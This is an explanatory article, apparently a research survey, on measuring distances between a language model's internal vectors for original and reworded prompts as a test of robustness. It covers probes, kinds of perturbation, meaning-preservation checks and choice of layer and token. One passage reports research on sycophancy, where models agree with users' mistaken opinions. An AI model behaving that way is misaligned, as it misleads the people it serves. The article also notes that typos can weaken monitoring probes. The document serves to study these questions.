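# Distances between original and reworded inputs as a test of whether a model's representations are robust

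## What the distance between an original and a reworded input is meant to show

A large language model turns its input into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. To test whether a model responds to the meaning of a question or mainly to its wording, researchers often give it a question and a reworded copy and measure the distance between the resulting vectors. Many take a short distance as a sign that the model represents the question's meaning, and a long one as a sign that the wording has too much influence.

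Researchers measure these distances because models often answer a question correctly and then fail on the same question in other words. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write rewordings that cause such failures, and counted only those that a judge model accepted as equivalent. Of the short factual questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it got about 10% wrong when given one rewording of each, and 26% when a failure on any of five rewordings counted. For Qwen2.5-3B, the much smaller model whose mistakes had guided the training, the figures were 40% and 87%. These counts show that wording affects a model's answers, but they don't show what happens inside the model.

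### From a prompt to a single vector

The prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" can be reworded as "Which city serves as the capital of Australia?" The model first splits each text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical tokenizer splits the original into seven tokens and the rewording into nine.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how a language model processes a prompt. An embedding layer maps each token to a vector and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using that token and the ones before it. After the tenth layer, for example, the original prompt still has seven vectors, but the one at "Australia" can also carry information about "capital". Only the vector at the last position, the question mark, can draw on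 the whole prompt. The model's output layer converts the final version of that vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each of these vectors is a representation at a given layer and token. Papers also call it a hidden state, an activation or an embedding.

If a prompt has seven tokens and its reworded copy has nine, their token vectors can't be subtracted one by one, so researchers reduce each prompt to a single vector. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) uses the last token's vector after layer 20 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) averages over all tokens, because a changed copy may be longer or shorter than its original. Subtracting the original's vector from the copy's gives the displacement, whose length is the distance. Besides paraphrases, researchers use typos, reordered clauses, translations and deliberately optimised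 attacks, and the term "perturbed input" covers all of these.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's representations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. The language model stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

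The usual score is AUROC, often shortened to AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-token vectors of simple true and false statements. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes scored at least 0.96 on the original wordings.

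### Three claims that need separate evidence

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as a model's ability to preserve correct behaviour under small changes that make no difference to meaning. That is a claim about answers. A distance between vectors is not yet evidence about answers, and discussions of robustness often run together three different things:

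- **Representational stability:** the representation moves little when the input changes, compared with the typical distance between unrelated inputs.
- **Behavioural robustness:** the answers stay the same, or equally good, when the wording changes and the meaning does not.
- **Generalising features:** whatever the model relies on to answer also works on inputs and wordings it has not met.

A model whose vectors change less than another's when the input is altered can still lose more of its correct answers. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added character-level noise to school maths problems and compared the averaged vectors at the last layer. The divergence was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama still solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved without noise, while Phi solved only 60–72%. Ranking the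 two models by raw distance would therefore have put their robustness in the wrong order. Some of the gap in divergence may reflect how spread out each model's vectors are in general, so it doesn't establish that Llama's representations are several times less stable.

A model's answers can also become more consistent across paired prompts during training while the distance between its representations of those prompts grows. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They paired plain questions with copies in which the user suggests a wrong answer. One method trained the model to give the same response to both prompts, and the other trained it to produce similar internal vectors for them. Both reduced sycophancy about equally well, but in Gemma 3 4B the response-based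 method increased the distance between the vectors for the paired prompts.

A model's answers can also be stable but bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in known ways, then applied seven methods that reward consistency, including the two just described. On the sycophantic models, every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Matching the original response is an improvement only if that response was good, and Irpan and colleagues had used only prompts on which the model behaved well before training.

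The claim about features needs separate evidence. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" fitted to the original wording of a set of questions scored an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in that wording. On paraphrases it scored between 0.52 and 0.59, little better than guessing, across models from four families. The fitted direction therefore depended on phrasing, but the models may still have contained the information, since another direction might have separated the paraphrased cases. Haller and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training new probes on the perturbed statements to test whether any usable separation remains.

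### The inference from a short distance

Someone who concludes from a short distance that a model treats two wordings alike is relying on four steps:

1. The rewording keeps the original's meaning.
2. The vector the researcher reads is one the model uses to produce its answer.
3. The distance is small on a sensible scale.
4. A small distance at that point means that the rest of the network treats the two inputs the same way.

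Language models write many of the rewordings, and they sometimes change the question's meaning. When Yu and colleagues had a judge model check paraphrases of one question set, those by Qwen2.5-3B kept the meaning only 65% of the time. Those by Qwen3-8B kept it 99% of the time, largely because they were near-copies. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports accuracy drops of 6 to 10 points on school science questions, but a manual check found that some of the paraphrases had added or dropped information. A paraphrase that changes the question should move the vector, so it can make a robust model look brittle, while a near-copy can make a brittle model look robust because it barely moves the vector.

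The test can also be circular. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* measures closeness in meaning by the distance between vector representations of the texts. If a researcher uses this measure to select rewordings and then reports short distances in a similar model, those distances are partly a result of the selection.

A model holds a vector for every token at every layer, and its answer may depend on ones the researcher never read, so even an accurately measured distance may reveal little about the answer. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts containing a wrong suggestion and overwrote its internal vectors with those from the same prompts without it. The model resisted the suggestion 49% of the time without intervention, 86% when the prompt's vectors were overwritten at all layers, and 65% when they were overwritten at layer 20 alone. Setting the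 distance to zero at one layer therefore gave less than half the improvement of doing so at every layer, because the suggestion could still affect the answer through the other layers.

Liu and Chu compared prompts that put the same question in different templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between these prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse inputs with the same meaning instead of clustering them. But whether 70 is large depends on how far apart unrelated prompts are at the same layer. If they are 700 apart, the reworded prompts are still relatively close. Vectors in such models also tend to get longer with depth, which increases the distances between them, so the growth alone cannot establish that the model pushes paraphrases apart in particular. Similarly, a small distance is not evidence of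 robustness if unrelated inputs are just as close together.

**Treatment downstream.** Liu and Chu also give the clearest account of why distance should matter at all. Write $h_0$ and $h_1$ for the representations of the two prompts, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ for the probability that the rest of the network gives to the next token $y$, here the correct answer. For a small displacement, the change in log probability is approximately the gradient multiplied by the displacement:

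$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient records how steeply the log probability changes as the vector moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of this kind can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so, to the same approximation,

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

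If the gradient has length 2, a displacement of length 0.05 can change the log probability by at most 0.1, or roughly 10% of the probability. If the gradient has length 20, the same displacement could change the probability by a factor of 2.7. A short distance is therefore reassuring only where the rest of the network is not too sensitive. A long displacement may still change the answer very little, because the bound is only an upper limit.

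The approximation assumes a small displacement, which is doubtful when distances reach 70, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors. They also tested the effect of displacement directly, and found that forcing it to zero at a chosen layer consistently reduced the models' sensitivity to the prompt. So distance has some causal effect on answers, though its size has to be measured case by case.

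### From vision to language models

The idea is older than large language models. Designers of image classifiers wanted invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when, for example, an object moves within the frame. They built some invariance into the architecture and generally assumed that two nearly identical images would get the same label.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this assumption fails. They used optimisation to find imperceptible changes that made a network misclassify an image, and called the altered images adversarial examples. How a change was chosen mattered more than its size. Random noise that left handwritten digits hardly readable still allowed 51% accuracy, while much smaller optimised changes reduced it to zero. Theorists are still trying to explain why networks are vulnerable to such small changes,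 as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) examined how everyday changes such as compression affect the vectors a network produces for images. The vectors of some images were as far from those of their own compressed copies as from those of unrelated pictures. To address this, they added a penalty to the training objective for the distance between an image's output vector and that of a noisy copy. The activation-matching method of Irpan and colleagues applies much the same idea to prompts.

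A few years later, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the converse problem in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They altered one image almost invisibly until its vector nearly matched that of a completely different image. In an ordinary network, then, two inputs with nothing in common can have vectors that are close together. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes were much harder to manipulate in this way.

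Text has no exact counterpart to an invisible change of pixels, so researchers use paraphrases and typos instead. In an early example, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) compared phrasings of instructions.

### Who uses the test now

Liu and Chu use distances to explain why prompts with the same meaning get different answers. Fu and Barez treat an unusually large distance as a warning sign, because the paraphrase that produces a model's worst response tends to lie that far from the original. They then train models to withstand such displacements. Irpan and colleagues use distance to test whether two training methods with similar results change a model in the same way. Haller and colleagues audit truthfulness probes with a related test, which measures how well true and false statements separate after perturbation rather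 than how far each statement moves.

Others compare layers within a model. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses invariance to perturbed copies of an input as one measure of how good each layer's representations are. Labiosa and colleagues examined whether the distance the vectors move at each layer shows which layer to repair when typos cause errors. They restored the clean vectors one layer at a time to see where this corrected the answer. In the two models where this procedure worked reliably enough for the main comparison, restoration tended to help least at the layers where the vectors had moved most.

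## Making reworded inputs that keep the meaning

Researchers begin the test by choosing a way to change the text, and then check that the change left the meaning alone.

### Kinds of change

The table shows common kinds of change applied to the question "Which country sold Alaska to the United States?", whose answer is Russia. The last column gives what a short distance would suggest if the change kept the meaning and unrelated questions are much further apart.

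| Kind of change | Example | What a short distance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Which coutnry sold Alsaka to the United States? | Misspelt words have much the same effect as correct ones |
| Formatting | WHICH COUNTRY SOLD ALASKA TO THE UNITED STATES? | Case and layout have little effect |
| Synonyms | Which nation sold Alaska to the United States? | Words with similar meanings are nearly interchangeable |
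| Sentence structure | Which country was it that sold Alaska to the United States? | Grammatical form has little effect |
| Free paraphrase | From which country did the United States buy Alaska? | The question matters more than its words or grammar |
| Irrelevant text | Alaska has millions of lakes. Which country sold Alaska to the United States? | The extra sentence has little influence |
| Translation | Quel pays a vendu l'Alaska aux États-Unis ? | The model represents the question similarly in both languages |
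| Optimised token swaps | Which country sold Alaska to the United teaspoon? | Even edits chosen to do damage have little effect |

These are separate properties. A model might be stable under typos because its training data contained many misspellings, and still be unstable under paraphrase.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 input changes in 11 families. Nearly all of them alter the tokens the model receives, including changes a reader may not notice, such as replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones. In some of Tran's examples, doubling a space in a science question turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

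Typos are easy to generate by rule and to increase in steps. Haller and colleagues insert one to five character errors into a statement. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses five levels of severity for every kind of change, and classifies each input by its measured severity rather than the level requested. This matters when a model writes the changes, because it may produce a light paraphrase when asked for a heavy one.

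Some rules for adding errors produce real words. In *RUPBench*, a collection of altered reasoning questions, Wang and Zhao (2024) swap words that sound alike, such as "meat" for "meet". This changes the literal meaning, so a stable representation would show that the model responds to the word the writer presumably intended.

Synonyms are rarely exact. In *PRSM*, Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) reworded the captions used to search for pictures with CLIP, a model that matches text to images. Changing "an image of" to "a picture of" left 89% of the top 100 results the same, but replacing two words describing the person in the picture with synonyms left only 63% the same. They note that part of this drop may reflect real differences in meaning between the synonyms. Imprecise synonyms could also explain some of the contrast in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which reports that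 changing vocabulary consistently lowers models' scores, while changing sentence structure has mixed effects and sometimes improves them.

Irrelevant text and translation need a different standard, because they should move even a good representation somewhat. The sentence about lakes adds information, and a model that has to answer in French must keep track of the language. The answer should stay the same, but a displacement of zero would mean that the vector didn't distinguish the two inputs.

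Optimised attacks search for the edits that do the most damage to a particular model. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, pick token positions at random and use the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements for each. They then try the replacements and keep the one that makes the whole text least probable under the model. The edits are not required to preserve meaning, so a large displacement after such an attack shows that a few edits can have a large effect, but not that the model treats two wordings of the same question differently.

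### Checking that the meaning survives

Equivalence needs a definition that a judge can apply. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judge equivalence by whether two questions could replace each other without changing the answer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for safety policies, where one word can change what a policy allows. Three people rated 500 pairs of policy texts on six points, including how strongly the rule binds, what it covers and which exceptions it makes. A pair passed only if all three found all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed at the first attempt.

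Few projects can afford that much human labour, so most rely on automatic filters. Faghih and colleagues use four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several paraphrases of each question, following tips such as "reorder the clauses" or "be more formal".
2. A word-overlap filter removes near-copies, meaning paraphrases that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the paraphrase and the original ask the same thing.
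4. A smaller model checks that each version entails the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be.

The entailment check has to run in both directions. "A red car stopped" entails "A car stopped", but not the reverse, so a one-way check could miss a lost detail.

Five annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on 94.6% to 98.0% of pairs from three other sets. Requiring a second model judge to agree raised agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%.

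Even a small error rate can affect many questions when each has several paraphrases. The GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of the paraphrases were flawed, at random, about half the questions would have at least one flawed paraphrase. These flaws would have a limited effect on the average distance, but the largest distance for a question could easily come from a flawed paraphrase.

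Flawed paraphrases can account for much of a strong model's apparent instability. Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model's result on the original question differed from its most common result across all the wordings. On GSM8K, adding GPT-5 as a second judge of the paraphrases halved this rate for GPT-4.1-mini, from 2.7% to 1.4%, but barely changed it for Llama-3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Their overall findings survive the stricter filtering, as they conclude.

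In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. To test whether their results depended on phrasing, they told Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts and keep every object, number, physical condition and option. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then independently judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning, kept the task constraints, used natural English and changed the wording substantially. Of the 285 rewrites, 262 passed all four criteria with both judges.

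Li and colleagues read 50 of the remaining rewrites and found no change of meaning. This is good evidence, but some of the others could still be flawed. If 5% of the rewrites were flawed, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 8% of the time.

### An audit of published rewrites

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited rewrites from RUPBench in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, a study of why some rewrites cause errors. They took 100 exam questions, each altered in six ways, and used AI-assisted screening to check the 600 altered questions against their originals for changes in negation, quantities, conditions and who did what to whom.

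| Family in RUPBench | What the rewrite does | Kept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Inserts a web address or social media handle | 100 |
| Stress test | Inserts a phrase such as "and true is true" | 100 |
| Red herring | Adds a plausible but irrelevant statement | 61 |
| Compound | Inserts words such as "although" and "several" | 0 |
| It-cleft | "It was the dog that chased the cat" | 0 |
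| Wh-cleft | "What the dog chased was the cat" | 0 |

It makes sense that the compound sentences were rejected, because a program that inserts "several" or "although" by rule can change the content. "Several" indicates quantity and "although" implies a contrast. The clefts are less clear-cut, because "It was the dog that chased the cat" describes the same event as "The dog chased the cat" but also suggests that nothing else chased it.

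More careful instructions can avoid some of these problems. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), the rewriting model must not change negations, modal verbs such as "may", or the scope of quantifiers. If it can't write a cleft without changing the content, it marks the sentence "not applicable".

RUPBench's rewrites had already passed a review in which ten people checked whether the changes altered the context or introduced misleading errors. Six approvals were enough to pass. The later audit is not decisive either, because some of its labels came from default decisions with listed exceptions. Its rejection of all 300 compound and cleft sentences may therefore reflect one decision per family rather than 300 separate readings. Hu and colleagues call the labels preliminary and recommend a new human audit.

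Qwen3-32B also failed no more often on the rejected rewrites than on the accepted ones. Among audited questions that it had answered correctly in their original form, the failure rates were 7.4% for rejected rewrites and 8.6% for accepted ones. Many of the rejected rewrites may therefore not have changed the correct answer. Until people have checked the disputed rewrites, a study that uses these families should report its distances both with and without them.

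### What model judges miss

A set of rewordings can have a high approval rate and still include obvious mistakes. In one of Tran's examples, "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, marked the two as having the same meaning. On average, the judge accepted 67% of the changes meant to preserve meaning and 15% of those that altered the content, but these rates are rough because Tran's test used only six original texts.

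Model judges also have biases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models were too ready to call sentences grammatical and model judges favoured their own outputs. Another study it cites found that, with instructions like those given to people, models matched the intended labels better than people did. As its title states, the paper found that validation by a model makes these benchmarks easier for language models, so a model that validates test items may remove the ones that other models would find hard.

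A similarity score from an embedding model can't replace a judge. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded prompts had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the common threshold of 0.80, while people rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. These scales aren't directly comparable, but a similarity of 0.93 doesn't guarantee that people will see two prompts as fully equivalent. Tran also found that embedding similarity has a correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, which limits its value as an independent check. Tran prefers edit distance, which measures how much of the text has changed, because it shows whether the judge is merely approving near-copies.

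People should therefore review rewrites that change negation, quantities or sentence structure, and any set of rewrites that the same model both wrote and judged. *FLUKE* (2025) similarly concludes, after extensive quality checks, that language models can make most kinds of linguistic change reliably but that some kinds may need human intervention.

Reviewers should also read the pairs with the largest displacements, in case the meaning changed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), for instance, lists "Let's move on to another topic." as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that.", although only the original states a refusal. Reviewers should also read a random sample of pairs without knowing the distances. If they remove flawed pairs only from those with the largest displacements, the model will look more stable than it is.

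### Comparison sets

Suppose that a paraphrase has passed every check and its vector lies at a distance of 10 from the original's. Four kinds of comparison, made in the same model and at the same layer and token position, help to interpret that number:

- Unrelated inputs, such as "Which gas do plants absorb from the air?", show how far apart vectors usually lie.
- The same words scrambled, as in "States to Alaska which the sold country United?", show how much of the closeness comes from shared vocabulary.
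- Minimal edits that change the meaning show whether the vector moves when it should. "Which country sold Louisiana to the United States?" differs from the original by one name, but its answer is France. A negation, as in "Which country did not sell Alaska to the United States?", serves the same purpose.
- Random edits, matched to an attack in number and position, show whether the attack's choice of replacements matters or whether any edits there would have had the same effect.

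The paraphrase, at a distance of 10, looks close to the original if the unrelated question is at 40. But if the Louisiana question is at 4, changing the name moves the vector less than rewording the question does, even though only the new name changes the answer. The vector may then mainly reflect shared words.

Tests that compare a model's answers also need edits that change the meaning, because a model that gave the same answer to everything would look perfectly stable under paraphrase. In one of Li and colleagues' scenes, a cat jumps from a low table onto a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. In the altered version, the cat falls from a high balcony towards stone and the cup falls towards a padded box. Across all the original scenes, where the person or animal was at low risk, GPT-5.6 Sol attended to them first in 31% of its answers. In ten altered scenes that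 put the person or animal in danger, it attended to them first every time. Its choices therefore depend on the facts of the scene, even if they don't always follow the greater risk.

Chan and colleagues matched random edits to their attack by making a control copy with a random token in every position where the attack had replaced one. In GPT-2, the attack disrupted both the outputs and the internal vectors more than the random replacements did, so the number of edits alone doesn't explain its effect. They also scrambled text by shuffling the tokens within one stretch of it, which changes only their order.

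### Measuring how unfamiliar the wording is

A reworded input may also move the vector because the wording is unusual. Researchers estimate this with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the tokens of a text improbable. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. If a three-token text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/512, the product becomes 1/4096 and the perplexity rises to 16.

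Most developers don't release their training data, so researchers use perplexity as a stand-in for how well that data covers a text. Haller and colleagues tested this on OLMo, a model with public training data. They altered a set of statements in various ways and counted how often each version's six-token sequences occurred in the data. Versions with more frequent sequences tended to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.69). This supports using perplexity as a rough measure for whole sets of inputs, but is weaker evidence for using it on any single prompt.

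Perplexity also puts different kinds of change on a common scale. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, unaltered text had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.917, or a perplexity of about 50. Replacing 5% of words with synonyms raised the perplexity to about 67, and mistyping 5% of characters raised it to about 370. An error in 5% of characters affects more than a fifth of five-letter words, so comparing synonyms with typos at the same 5% rate would compare a mild change with a severe one.

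Unfamiliar wording and changed meaning can occur separately. "Which coutnry sold Alsaka to the United States?" is unfamiliar but keeps the meaning, while the Louisiana question is familiar but changes it. In Haller and colleagues' data, negating statements reversed their truth without raising average perplexity, while typos raised it without affecting the truth. Perplexity therefore can't show whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning.

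If a study compares clean questions only with misspelt ones, a large distance between their representations could reflect either sensitivity to wording in general or difficulty with rare tokens. Researchers can separate the two by recording the perplexity of every input and comparing paraphrases with meaning-changing edits of similar perplexity. Ordinary paraphrases help keep perplexity low, but testing unfamiliar wording requires unusual rewrites that still keep the meaning. Haller and colleagues used artificial changes partly because such rewrites are hard to produce automatically.

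## Choosing the layer and token at which to read the representation

After running the original and reworded inputs through the model, the researcher has to decide which vectors to compare. A model with 32 layers computes 288 vectors for a nine-token question, one for each token at every layer. The same pair of inputs may have nearly identical vectors at one layer and token, but vectors further apart than those of two unrelated prompts at another.

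### How far the effect of a typo reaches

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied how single typos affect Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In prompts of 100 to 300 words, they replaced one letter with an adjacent one on the keyboard, then compared the representations of the clean and misspelt versions at four layers of each model. For measurements at the typo itself, they used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so that every token had an exact counterpart in the other version.

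They report the change as an angle because the typos turned the vectors without noticeably changing their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way are 0° apart, and between vectors of equal length, a larger angle means a larger distance.

At the misspelt token, the misspelling rotated the vector by 43° to 56° on average, with no consistent trend from early to late layers. About ten tokens later, the rotation was below 15% of its initial size, or roughly 6° to 8°, at all four layers in Llama and at the deepest layer tested in the other two models.

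| What differs between the two prompts | Where the vectors are | Average angle |
|---|---|---|
| One typo | At the misspelt token, in three models | 43° to 56° |
| One typo | At the end of the message, ten tokens after the typo, in Llama's layer 31 | 4.7° |
| Everything (unrelated prompts) | At the end of the message, in Llama's layer 31 | 34.6° |

The angles in the first and last rows come from different positions, so they don't show that one typo changes a vector more than replacing the whole prompt does. At the end of the message, where David and colleagues measured the unrelated prompts, the typo moved the vector by only 4.7°, or 14% of the baseline. A fair baseline for the misspelt token would compare tokens in the middle of unrelated prompts, and it could well be larger than 34.6°. In their discussion, David and colleagues mistakenly attribute the misspelt token's angles (43° to 56°)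 to the end of the message.

Reading at the end of the message doesn't guarantee a small shift either, because the typo may be near the end. In one example, changing "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?" turned the vector at the end of the message by 44.2°. That is more than the baseline for unrelated prompts, although the baseline may not suit such a short question. Llama still answered "Paris" and pointed out the probable misspelling.

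David and colleagues also checked whether typos changed the models' responses. They generated 600 pairs of responses to clean and misspelt prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 594 pairs and refused the other six, which all came from one prompt about biosecurity. In 94.6% of the judged pairs, the model had understood the misspelt prompt as the same request, but only 76.6% of the pairs had equivalent responses. The rest differed in content, in depth or in whether the model complied. The rate of equivalent responses was 82–96% with light typos and 50–76% with heavy ones, depending on the model and the type of request. These prompts contained more errors than the single typos in the table, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often a shift of 4.7° changes a response.

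Ordinary typing errors can also make monitoring probes less reliable when those probes depend on the vector at a single position.

### Last token, average or first generated token

The last token is a natural place to read the representation because its vector can depend on the whole prompt. In a chat model, however, "last token" can mean the last token of the user's text, the marker that ends the user's turn, or the final token of the template before the response begins. A typo in the user's last word is one token away from some of these positions and several away from others.

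Reading the representation at a token further from the edit makes the shift smaller, but not necessarily because the model has recovered the meaning. David and colleagues added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message and read the representation at the end of that text. They point out that the fixed text then dominates the vector. Unrelated prompts followed by the same text would probably have more similar vectors too, so a researcher who reads at that token also needs to measure the baseline distance between unrelated prompts there.

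Averaging over all the prompt's tokens, often called mean pooling, dilutes a local change. If a typo moves one of 20 token vectors by 10 units and leaves the rest unchanged, the average moves by 0.5. Averaging also removes much of the information about word order, which can make paraphrases look more alike. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, demonstrated this with DeepSeek-V3 by comparing two ways of combining the vectors of each sentence's last few tokens, averaging them and joining them end to end. Averaging made paraphrases more similar and made sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings less similar, so it can make the same model look more sensitive to meaning.

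They also informally tried the last token alone and found similar patterns but a weaker signal. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared averages with last tokens more systematically. Each test used a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shared many of the sentence's words but differed in meaning. A representation passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Averages generally passed more often than last tokens, by a clear margin on factual statements in which the distractor named a different entity and by a smaller one on descriptions with subtler changes.

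The third common choice is to read the representation at the first token of the answer. Sun and colleagues did this to compare instructions, using the vector from the next-to-last layer. One of their models, Flan-T5, has separate stacks of layers for the prompt and the answer, so the start of the answer has its own vector. Most current chat models use one stack for both. In those models, the vector at the end of the prompt produces the first answer token, and the vector at the answer token exists only after the model has chosen that token. If one version of a question gets an answer beginning "The" and the other gets an answer beginning "Canberra", the distance between the vectors at those tokens partly reflects the difference in words. If both answers begin "The", the shared word may bring the vectors closer together. A paper that reads the representation at the start of the answer should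 therefore state which of the two vectors it uses.

Later parts of the answer can carry more of the prompt's meaning. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B picture captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then tested whether captions with similar vectors belonged to pictures that an image model also represents as similar. The agreement was 0.184 for vectors averaged over the prompt and 0.410 for vectors averaged over 128 generated tokens. Averaging helped only with the generated tokens. In the prompt, the average did no better than the best single tokens near the end, probably because early prompt tokens contain no information from later ones and so dilute the average.

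This is evidence about how much meaning the vectors carry, but it doesn't show that they are stable under rewording. A model may write different but equally good answers to a question and its paraphrase, in which case the averages would differ because the answers do. Giving the model the same answer text after both prompts removes that difference, but the shared text carries the same risk as the fixed suffix.

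The right position in a long answer also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites evidence that probes for truthfulness work much better at the tokens that state the answer than elsewhere. It therefore takes the vector at the end of the first sentence, by which point models have often given their answer, rather than at the end of the response.

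### When the two versions have different numbers of tokens

A misspelling often breaks a word into more tokens. If "Australia" is one token and "Austarlia" is three, every later token moves two places to the right. The tenth vectors of the two prompts then represent different words, and the distance between them can be large even if the model has handled the typo perfectly. Cutting both prompts to the same length doesn't solve this, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparisons.

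David and colleagues avoided the problem at the misspelt token by using only typos that don't change the number of tokens. This gives a clean comparison, but it leaves out typos that split a word into unfamiliar pieces, and these may affect the model differently.

Averaging over tokens works for prompts of any length. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses it to compare prompts in different languages, on the grounds that matching them token by token is difficult and adds noise. The paper acknowledges that the average hides differences between individual tokens.

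When only a few words have changed, researchers can match the words across the two inputs and compare the representations at each word's last token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) provides evidence for this choice. The experimenters split words that normally form a single token, such as "cats", into two to five pieces, then translated the last piece's vector into the closest word in the model's vocabulary. From layer 8 onwards, this often recovered the whole word, and the success rate peaked at more than 80% in layer 15. In earlier layers, the last piece may not yet represent the whole word, so a large distance there may show only that the model hasn't finished combining the pieces.

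*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) also reads the representation at a word's last piece, comparing intact words in Llama 2-7B with split ones, such as "table" with "ta" and "ble". *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) finds that models can recover many whole words even from text split into single characters. But it counts a word as recovered if it appears at any position in the text, so it is weaker evidence that the last piece is the right place to read the representation.

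Longer prompts built from a template can be matched section by section. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares a 166-token prompt with a 142-token copy that lacks an instruction about an eight-month time horizon. The instruction occupies positions 83 to 106, so position 107 in the long prompt corresponds to position 83 in the short one. The method uses headings such as "SITUATION" and "TASK" as fixed points, interpolates between them, and leaves the missing instruction unmatched. Removing the instruction changes the meaning, so this pair is not a rewording, but the same alignment would work for reworded prompts that keep their headings. Free paraphrases rarely have such fixed points, so an average over tokens or a position after the end of both texts is usually a better choice for them.

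Software can also read the representation at the wrong token without any warning. To process prompts of different lengths together, programs often add filler tokens in front of the shorter ones, which moves the real tokens to the right. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) discloses that it did not adjust its stored positions for this, so some of its vectors came from before the intended token. The paper did not rescore its results with corrected positions. In a distance test, the reading position could be off by different amounts for an original and its reworded copy, because they may need different amounts of filler. Printing the token at each chosen position for a few pairs is a quick way to catch this error.

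### How wording and meaning trade places with depth

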